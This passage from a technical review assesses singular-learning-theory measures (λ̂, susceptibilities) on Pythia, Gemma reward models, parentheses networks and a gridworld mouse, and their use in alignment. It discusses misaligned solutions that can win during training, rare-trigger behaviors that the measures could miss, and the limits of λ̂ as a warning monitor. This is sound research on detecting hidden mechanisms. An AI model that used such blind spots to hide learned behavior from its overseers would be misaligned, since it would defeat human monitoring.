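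These tests didn't include Urdshals and colleagues' adaptive sampler. However, with their γ of 300, each weight can move by about 0.06 once a chain has settled. We calculate from Ji and colleagues' figures that this is more than twice the size of a typical weight in Pythia-1B, so a settled chain would probably also leave the region.

### No plateau

Since they couldn't rely on SGLD, Ji and colleagues drew random displacements inside the region, measured the loss directly, and found that it was almost exactly quadratic. When the displacements were 2.5 percent of the typical weight, the average loss differed by 0.04 percent from the value predicted from the Fisher information. At 10 percent, the difference was below 1 percent.

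For a quadratic loss, λ̂ is the soft count of curved directions given earlier, and it depends on the settings only through the ratio nβ/γ. It can be calculated without sampling if the curvatures are known. Ji and colleagues estimated the distribution of curvatures for all 144 components at all 154 checkpoints, so they could calculate the quadratic part of λ̂ at any temperature. They expressed weights in units of their typical size, so the values of nβ/γ below aren't directly comparable with those from other studies.

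The table shows the factor by which the estimate grew at the final checkpoint with each tenfold increase in nβ/γ. We calculated the first two factors from the medians that Ji and colleagues report, and took the others directly from their paper.

| Increase in nβ/γ | Growth of the estimate |
|---|---|
| 100 to 1,000 | 6.7 times |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 4.8 times |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 3.9 times |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 4.0 times |
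| 1 million to 10 million | 6.7 times |
| 10 million to 100 million | 8.4 times |

In the middle of this range, the estimate grew roughly as the 0.6 power of nβ/γ. It then grew faster, as very many weakly curved directions began to contribute. For a typical attention head, we get an estimate of around 2,000 at nβ/γ = 1 million and 120,000 at 100 million. The head has 2.1 million parameters, so the estimate could keep rising to about a million.

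More training data would probably not bring Pythia-1B to a plateau. If we keep the weights within 5 percent of their typical size and use Watanabe's temperature for the whole training set, nβ/γ is about 20,000 when each context counts as one example and 28 million when each token does. At both values, the estimate still grows severalfold with each tenfold increase in nβ/γ. The comparison is loose because the loss here covers only brackets, but it suggests that the missing plateau isn't just a result of the small nβ that experimenters use.

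The calculation shows that these curvatures have no gap, so they resemble the earlier evenly spread example far more than those of the deep linear networks on which Lau and colleagues validated the estimator. It doesn't rule out a plateau at even larger nβ/γ.

### Do the estimates pick out the important components?

Ji and colleagues measured each component's importance by zero-ablation, setting its output to zero and recording how much the model's predictions changed. They then compared how the 144 components ranked by importance with how they ranked by λ̂ at the final checkpoint. They computed λ̂ with the more exact sampler at nβ = 1,000, where it passed its convergence checks.

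| Components | Weight units | Bracket strings | Natural text |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 144 | Relative to typical size | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 128 attention heads | Relative to typical size | 0.51 | −0.18 |
| All 144 | Raw | 0.86 | 0.56 |

These are rank correlations, so 1 would mean the same order. The correlation is also clearly positive among the heads alone and among the MLPs alone (0.80 for the 16 MLPs), so the difference between the two groups doesn't fully explain the 0.64.

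In relative units, λ̂ was nearly useless as a guide on brackets in natural text. That test had only 177 scored positions, compared with 5,493 for the bracket strings, and Ji and colleagues hadn't identified a circuit there. The mismatch with ablation was about as large when they weakened each component's output by only 1 percent, so it didn't come from removing components completely. Zero-ablation changes a component's output in one direction, while λ̂ averages over all the directions its weights could move in.

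The raw-unit results are better for both kinds of text, though natural text still gives worse results. The raw measurement used displacements of a different size, so the units may not account for the whole difference. The dependence on units is still a concern because λ is the same in any coordinates, yet the components ranked differently in the two sets of estimates, with a correlation of only 0.72 on the bracket strings.

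These estimates don't show that λ̂ is better than simpler measures. They used nβ/γ = 10, where the soft count is nearly proportional to the Fisher trace, the sum of all the curvatures. Their rank correlation with the trace was 0.997, so ranking the components by the trace alone would have given almost the same result.

### Following components through training

Ji and colleagues compared changes in each component's Fisher trace with changes in its importance, measured by zero-ablation, across successive checkpoints. After they controlled for the loss, the size of the weights and the training step, the median rank correlation across components was 0.51, and the correlation was positive for 97 percent of them. They retested 33 components on a second set of bracket strings and found a similar result.

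Most of this was a trend shared across the model. Replacing each component's own ablation curve with the median curve for all the components gave a correlation of 0.50, and using the curve of another component chosen at random gave 0.26. The trace usually matched the component's own curve a little better than other components' curves, but it wouldn't reliably show which component had changed.

A component's trace can change even when its own weights don't. Ji and colleagues swapped groups of weights between checkpoints to find which ones caused a component's trace to rise late in training. Almost all of the rise came from changes in earlier layers, which supply the component's input. Changes in the component's own weights would have lowered the trace slightly. This complicates studies that track the estimate for a single attention head and attribute its changes to that head.

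The soft count at nβ/γ = 1 million was more specific to each component. Its changes correlated at 0.40 with the component's own ablation effect and at 0.13 with the median curve. But for the 26 circuit components, the correlation with their own effect was only 0.09, compared with 0.56 for the trace. Ji and colleagues explain that circuit components become more important by acting more strongly along directions that are already sharply curved. Such a direction already contributes its maximum of one half to the count, so making it ten times more curved adds almost nothing.

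λ has the same property. Suppose a model outputs sθ plus noise of variance one, where θ is a trained parameter equal to 1 and s is a fixed number. Then λ is 1/2 for every nonzero s, while setting θ to zero produces a divergence of s²/2, which can be tiny or enormous. A more accurate estimate of λ could therefore be a worse guide to which components matter.

A much simpler measurement matched the ablation effect best. Ji and colleagues scaled a component's whole output up and down slightly and calculated how sharply the predictions responded. Changes in this number had a correlation of 0.97 with changes in the ablation effect, and after they accounted for it, the trace added almost nothing. That isn't very surprising, since zero-ablation also scales the output, all the way to zero.

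Estimates for single components also miss components that back each other up. At step 32,000, removing all eight first-layer heads together reduced the model's preference for the correct bracket by 2.80, but the effects of removing them one at a time added up to 0.08. During training, the sum of the eight traces followed the summed effects of removing single heads and had almost no relation to the effect of removing all eight together.

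### What does λ̂ add beyond curvature?

Inside the region where predictions are preserved, the non-quadratic part of the loss contributes very little to λ̂. Ji and colleagues calculated that its contribution was typically 0.03 percent of the estimate at nβ/γ = 10,000. Singular learning theory is interesting largely because it handles directions in which the loss is flatter than a quadratic, and these directions made no visible difference to the estimate here.

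Estimates outside the region show more, but they are harder to interpret. Ji and colleagues also ran SGLD on every component at every checkpoint, with the weak pull in the fourth row of the table above. For the full model, the curve of λ̂ was nearly the loss curve turned upside down, with a correlation of 0.99 between λ̂ and minus the loss. Hoogland and colleagues found a similar pattern in several stages of training their smaller transformers.

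During training, Pythia-1B comes to represent how far back the most recent open bracket is. Ji and colleagues tracked this by testing how well a linear formula could read the distance from the model's internal activity. These SGLD estimates, taken for single components, had a correlation of 0.46 with that score after accounting for the loss, the size of the weights and the training step. No local measurement followed the score, with correlations of −0.23 for the trace and 0.09 for the count at nβ/γ = 1 million. However, changes in the SGLD estimates and the score between neighbouring checkpoints had a correlation of only 0.02, so the estimates followed the slow trend without showing when the representation improved.

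Ji and colleagues also found a small effect beyond curvature in pairs of components. They measured how much changing one component alters the model's response to changing the other. For pairs in the circuit, this measure had correlations of 0.14 to 0.16 with the extra effect of removing both components together, compared with about 0.05 for other pairs. The measure uses higher derivatives of the model's outputs and is separate from λ̂.

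### How far the Pythia-1B results reach

The study shows the missing plateau only for bracket prediction, a synthetic task, in single components of one model, Pythia-1B. Most of its measurements use a single set of 128 strings. Natural text involves many more patterns, so we expect an even wider spread of curvatures there, but nobody has measured it.

The trends over time also depend on the units. Ji and colleagues normally measured displacements relative to the size of the weights at the end of training, so that the same number meant the same change at every checkpoint. For seven components, they repeated the measurement using the size of the weights at each checkpoint. Because the weights grew during training, this could turn a falling trend in curvature into a rising one. In the third layer's MLP, half the Fisher trace fell from 2.80 to 0.51 during training in the fixed units but rose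 from 0.13 to 0.51 in the changing ones. Four of the seven components reversed direction like this.

### A reward model with 9 billion parameters

One of the largest models studied with this kind of sampling is a reward model based on Google's Gemma 2 9B. Reward models score answers so that developers can train chatbots to produce better ones, but they tend to prefer long and heavily formatted answers. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) tried to reduce this bias in the Gemma-based model by changing how much each training example counts.

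In one study, researchers sampled parameters around the trained model but, instead of estimating λ, measured the covariance between the loss on each training example and the loss on a benchmark, RM-Bench. The negative of this covariance is called a susceptibility. It predicts how the average benchmark loss over the sampled distribution would change if the training example counted for more. They used the susceptibilities of 74,508 examples to calculate a weight for each one, chosen to improve the model where style points to the wrong answer and make it worse where style points to the right one. Then they trained the model again with these weights.

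Accuracy on the hard part of RM-Bench, where the worse answer has the more elaborate style, rose from 42.4 to 56.6 percent. On the easy part it fell from 87.6 to 73.6 percent, and overall accuracy hardly changed. A reweighting based only on answer length did much worse. Weights calculated on the 9-billion-parameter model also reduced the bias in Gemma models with 2 billion and 27 billion parameters, and partly reduced it in a Llama model.

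On the hard part of RM-Bench, accuracy rose by 36 percentage points in the chat category and did not change in the code category. Accuracy fell by 44 points on the easy part of the category that tests whether the model recognizes when a harmless request deserves an answer. Wang, Donoway and Murfet traced this drop largely to a small group of training examples that the new weights had singled out, and confirmed it with a further experiment. They used RM-Bench both to calculate the weights and to judge the result. On a second benchmark, which they had used only to choose the settings, accuracy fell by 1.4 points.

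The theory behind susceptibilities is also asymptotic, with the estimates converging to the right values as nβ goes to infinity while β goes to zero. The experiment used nβ = 300 and γ = 50,000, which keeps the weights about 13 times closer to their trained values than γ = 300 does. The higher accuracy on the hard part was measured by testing the retrained models directly, so it doesn't depend on those estimates being accurate.

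## Which uses in alignment research depend on the limit?

Alignment researchers hope to use λ to detect what a network has learned when its loss and outputs don't show it. Most of their uses of λ̂ don't formally need the fixed-dimension limit. The main exception is predicting which of two solutions training will favor, because that prediction relies on the free energy formula. Some of the more worrying arguments about alignment depend on such predictions.

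### What the measure is for

Alignment means getting an AI system to try to do what people want. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) points out that most alignment techniques work by changing the training data, such as by adding examples of good behavior or people's judgements of the model's answers. The data shape the network's internal structure, and that structure determines what the network does in new situations. Two networks can do equally well on the training data but compute their answers differently, and so behave differently elsewhere. The paper concludes that testing alone can't show that a widely used, generally intelligent system is safe.

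Developmental interpretability tries to fill this gap by studying how structure forms during training. If λ̂ changes when a network acquires a new mechanism, researchers know which checkpoints to examine, even if the loss curve looks smooth.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues consider the objection that developers have come this far by trial and error and may not need a theory. They reply that steam engines were also first developed by tinkering, but became dangerous at high pressures until engineers understood thermodynamics. They concede it is quite plausible that nobody will ever understand neural networks well enough, but think recent progress in interpretability makes the attempt worthwhile.

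### Noticing a change

Detecting a transition means comparing λ̂ between checkpoints, so λ̂ needn't be close to λ. But the transition may be undetectable in λ̂ if the new structure affects only rare inputs. Suppose a network learns a behavior that affects one token in a million. The loss is an average over tokens, so a direction with a curvature of 100 on those tokens and 0 on the rest has a curvature of 0.0001 overall. At nβ = 30 and γ = 300, it adds 0.000005 to λ̂, and a thousand such directions add 0.005. In the limit, each direction adds 1/2 to λ, so the thousand add 500. Measuring λ̂ on text that triggers the behavior would help, but researchers would need to know the trigger.

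### Susceptibilities

A susceptibility measures how the sampled distribution responds to a small change in the data. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, define it for any quantity φ that depends on the parameters. Let h be the share of some other text, such as computer code, mixed into the data, and let ⟨φ⟩ be the average of φ over the sampled distribution. Then

χ = (1/nβ) · d⟨φ⟩/dh = −Cov(φ, ΔL),

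where ΔL is the loss on the new text minus the loss on the original text. The second equality follows from differentiating the distribution, whose logarithm changes by −nβΔL per unit of h, apart from a constant. It holds at any nβ, whereas the convergence theorems for susceptibilities need the limit. So does reading χ as the rate at which λ itself changes.

Baker and colleagues set φ to the rise in loss when only one attention head's weights change. They used the two-layer, 3-million-parameter language model from earlier studies, with nβ = 30 and γ = 300, and calculated a susceptibility for each head and each of many thousands of tokens in context. At their step size of 0.001, the influence of the sampler's starting point fades in about seven steps, far fewer than the 100 in each chain.

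Most of the variation was common to all the heads, 95 percent in the first layer and 99 percent in the second. The next largest pattern accounted for 1.8 percent in the first layer and 0.4 percent in the second, and it separated the heads of the induction circuit from the others in all four training runs examined. The circuit was already known, so the result is more a check of the method than a discovery.

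Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, looked for patterns that nobody had specified beforehand. They computed susceptibilities in Pythia-14M for 780,000 tokens in context and found 510 clusters. The clusters separated asterisks that mean multiplication from those that mark italics, and grouped different variable names that followed a multiplication sign. About half the clusters (259) matched features that sparse autoencoders, a different method, had found in Pythia-70M.

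The same groups of tokens also stayed closer together than random groups in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. But clustering the larger models directly gave only 241 to 358 clusters. Gordon and colleagues suggest that larger models are harder to sample and that they respond to more patterns, which blurs the clusters. They say nobody has yet demonstrated the method on a frontier model.

### Which of two solutions wins?

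Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use the free energy formula to argue that alignment could fail even if the training data specify the right behavior perfectly. Suppose the aligned solution has the lowest loss but a large λ, while a misaligned solution has slightly higher loss and a smaller λ. The posterior can then favor the misaligned solution until there is enough data.

Suppose one solution has a loss 0.001 higher than another's but a learning coefficient λ that is 1,000 lower. With n examples, the simpler solution loses 0.001n in log posterior weight from its worse fit and gains 1,000 log n from its smaller λ. These terms balance when n/log n is a million, at n ≈ 1.7 × 10⁷. At 10 million examples the simpler solution is ahead by about 6,100, and at 100 million it is behind by about 82,000. Near the balance point, about 10,000 more examples shift nearly all the posterior weight to the better-fitting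 solution.

In the limit, the posterior always concentrates on the solution with the lower loss. The worrying case, where it favors a solution with higher loss, occurs only at finite n, so the formula must already be accurate there. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues assume that the smaller terms cancel. Elliott and colleagues also ignore these terms in calculating when the posterior switches between solutions, and note that a different prior can delay or remove the switch.

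The crossing also moves if the coefficients change with scale. The exact replacement for 1,000 log n is then the area under the curve of the gap in λ̂ against log nβ. For example, suppose the complex solution constrains 2,000 extra directions, all with curvature μ, and the prior in each is a Gaussian of standard deviation 0.02 centered on the solution. The gap in λ is 1,000 whatever μ is, but each direction adds ½ log(1 + 0.0004μn) to the free energy. The last row of the table instead assumes that the gap keeps growing at about the rate that Ji and colleagues found for λ̂ in part of the range they studied in Pythia-1B.

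| Gap in λ̂ between the solutions | Examples at the switch |
|---|---|
| 1,000 at every scale | 17 million |
| Rises to 1,000, with μ = 1 | 8 million |
| Rises to 1,000, with μ = 0.01 | 2.3 million |
| Rises to 1,000, with μ = 0.001 | None, the complex solution is always ahead |
| 1,000 at nβ = 30, then grows as the 0.6 power of nβ | 22 trillion |

Even exact values of λ for both solutions wouldn't tell us when the posterior switches between them, and a gap measured at nβ = 30 could lead us to predict the switch too early by a factor of a million. The qualitative argument still holds, because a solution that occupies more volume can outweigh a slightly better one at finite n. But we can't tell from published estimates whether this happens at the scale of a real training run.

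### Choosing data to steer what a network learns

If susceptibilities predict how a change in the data changes a network, one can also start with a desired change in the network and find the change in the data that would produce it. Wang and Murfet (2026) do this in *Patterning*. They write the response as dμ = χ dh, where μ (no longer a curvature) lists the averages to be changed and h lists the weights of the training examples, and then solve for the smallest dh that gives the desired dμ.

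Their first experiment targeted the induction circuit in the 3-million-parameter model. They used the second pattern in the susceptibilities to select tokens, multiplied the loss on the most strongly selected ones by 0, 1, 2 or 4, and trained four networks at each setting. With a weight of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. Higher weights made them form earlier, and networks trained at a weight of 4 often had three induction heads instead of the usual one or two.

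This is less surprising given that the selected tokens are largely ones that an induction head helps to predict, so removing them removes most of the benefit of having one. A comparison with tokens selected by a simple rule for repeated pairs would show how much the susceptibilities add. Computing the susceptibilities took about 500 times as much compute as training the original model.

The second experiment is closer to the alignment problem. Small transformers learn to judge whether a string of up to 40 parentheses is correctly nested. The training data leave out every string that has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but is wrongly nested. A network can therefore get perfect training accuracy either by checking the nesting or just by counting. Its accuracy on the omitted strings is near 1 if it checks nesting and near 0 if it counts.

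Wang and Murfet measured how each of 1,024 training strings affected λ̂ in networks of both types. They generated more strings like those that affected one type much more than the other, then trained 100 new networks on each version of the data.

| Strings added | Intended change in λ̂ | Measured change in λ̂ | Mean accuracy on omitted strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.310 |
| Correct except for two extra closing parentheses | Up for nesting | Up for nesting, almost none for counting | 0.004 |
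| Counts differ by two, with closing parentheses ahead for at least as long as opening ones | Up for counting | Down for both, most for nesting | 0.497 |

In the second row, all 100 networks learned to count. Both shifts went in the intended direction. These accuracies are experimental results that hold whether or not λ̂ is close to λ.

The explanation does depend on the limit. Both solutions fit the training data perfectly, so the free energy formula predicts that the one with the smaller λ wins. Wang and Murfet measured λ̂ at nβ = 100 and γ = 500. In the third row, λ̂ moved in the wrong direction for the counting networks, though the gap between the two types moved as intended. They suspect the change in the data was too large for a linear approximation.

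A simpler explanation would also fit. A string that breaks the nesting rule only at its end favors counting, while a string with too many closing parentheses for much of its length favors checking nesting.

### Stages in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a network learns from rewards for its actions. Elliott and colleagues prove a free energy formula for this setting, with regret (the shortfall from the best possible expected reward) in place of loss. The proof assumes that no episode can earn more than the best expected reward from its starting position, which rules out lucky outcomes. They predict that training should move in steps from simple policies with high regret to complex policies with low regret.

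They tested this in a game where a mouse looks for cheese on an 11 × 11 grid. In 40 percent of episodes the cheese is in the top-left corner, and otherwise it can be anywhere. They identified the phases from the mouse's behavior, without using λ̂, and estimated λ̂ in 25 networks at nβ = 1,000. We calculated the last two columns from the rules of the game, assuming that the mouse follows each policy exactly.

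| Phase | Behavior | Mean λ̂ | Regret | Average regret of sampled networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left at random | 28 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| 2 | Goes to the corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| 3 | Goes straight to the cheese | 329 | 0 | 0.33 |

The estimate λ̂ rose at each transition, as predicted. But if the sampled networks' average regret had stayed constant, λ̂ would have risen by about 140 at the first transition and 370 at the second, more than the actual rises of 98 and 203. As in several stages of the small transformers, the trained network's improvement is enough to explain the rise. The measurements are still a valid description of training, but they are a weak test of the theorem.

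Elliott and colleagues predicted the start of phase 2 to within about 9 percent, but they did so by fitting a line to two settings of the game, without using λ̂ or the crossing formula.

Within phase 3, λ̂ slowly declined in every run although the policy hardly changed. Developmental interpretability researchers are looking for signals like this, which show up in neither the regret nor the behavior. Elliott and colleagues think the network was moving to a simpler representation of the same policy. Growing weights can also lower λ̂, so the decline alone doesn't establish that the representation became simpler.

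The middle phase matters for alignment because a developer who stopped training there would have a mouse that seeks the corner instead of the cheese, and wouldn't discover this by testing with the cheese in the corner.

### Gradient descent is not Bayesian learning

The crossing formula describes a posterior, but developers train networks by gradient descent. A posterior can shift to a distant solution as soon as that solution has more weight, while gradient descent moves in small steps and may never reach it.

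The parentheses networks show how much ordinary training can differ from Bayesian learning. Trained on the same 200,000 strings, some networks learned to count and others learned to check nesting, depending on their initial weights and the order of the data. If the two solutions' coefficients differed by only 5, the formula would give odds of about e^61 to 1 in favor of the solution with the smaller coefficient. Unless the other terms offset this, a Bayesian learner would almost always learn the same solution.

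Wang and Murfet call the link between the two kinds of learning a hypothesis, and count their retraining results as evidence for it. Elliott and colleagues list the link as an open problem. They compare the two kinds of learning by setting n to the number of episodes the network has trained on, but no one has proved that the network then resembles the posterior at that n.

This gap affects predictions about where training will go. It matters much less when λ̂ and susceptibilities are used as measurements, because they describe the region around a trained network's parameters, regardless of how training reached them.

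### What would a warning signal need?

Before relying on λ̂ to flag dangerous changes in a frontier model, a developer would need to know how often it raises false alarms and how often it misses real changes. Suppose one checkpoint in 1,000 marks the appearance of a dangerous mechanism, and a test detects 90 percent of these events but also raises a false alarm at 1 percent of ordinary checkpoints. The test would raise about ten false alarms per 1,000 checkpoints, and only about 8 percent of all its alarms would be real. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the false alarm rate is below 1 percent would take about 300 independent tests on training without dangerous changes, with no alarms. Neighboring checkpoints from the same run don't count as independent tests.

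Estimating the miss rate requires networks with known hidden mechanisms. Patterning is one way to make them, since it can produce networks that differ mainly in whether they have a particular circuit. Ideally, testers who don't know which networks have the circuit would then try to identify them from λ̂. Murfet co-wrote the position paper, both susceptibility studies, *Patterning* and the reinforcement learning study, so tests by an independent group would be especially valuable.

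Cost is a smaller obstacle for whole-model estimates than for detailed ones. Baker and colleagues spent about $2,000 computing susceptibilities for all 384 attention heads in one checkpoint of Pythia-410M, and $5,000 doing the same for one checkpoint of Pythia-1.4B. If cost is proportional to active parameters, the same analysis of a model like Kimi K2 would cost roughly $110,000 per checkpoint. A single estimate for the whole model might cost a few hundred dollars, but raising nβ enough to detect rare behaviors would cost far more.

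The sampler also needs the model's weights, its gradients and text similar to the training data, so access through a chat interface or an ordinary API isn't enough. In reinforcement learning, where the model's own actions change its data, evaluators would have to keep the test episodes and rewards fixed to make checkpoints comparable. They would also need checkpoints saved often enough to catch the change. An outside evaluator who receives only the finished model can't compare its λ̂ with earlier values.
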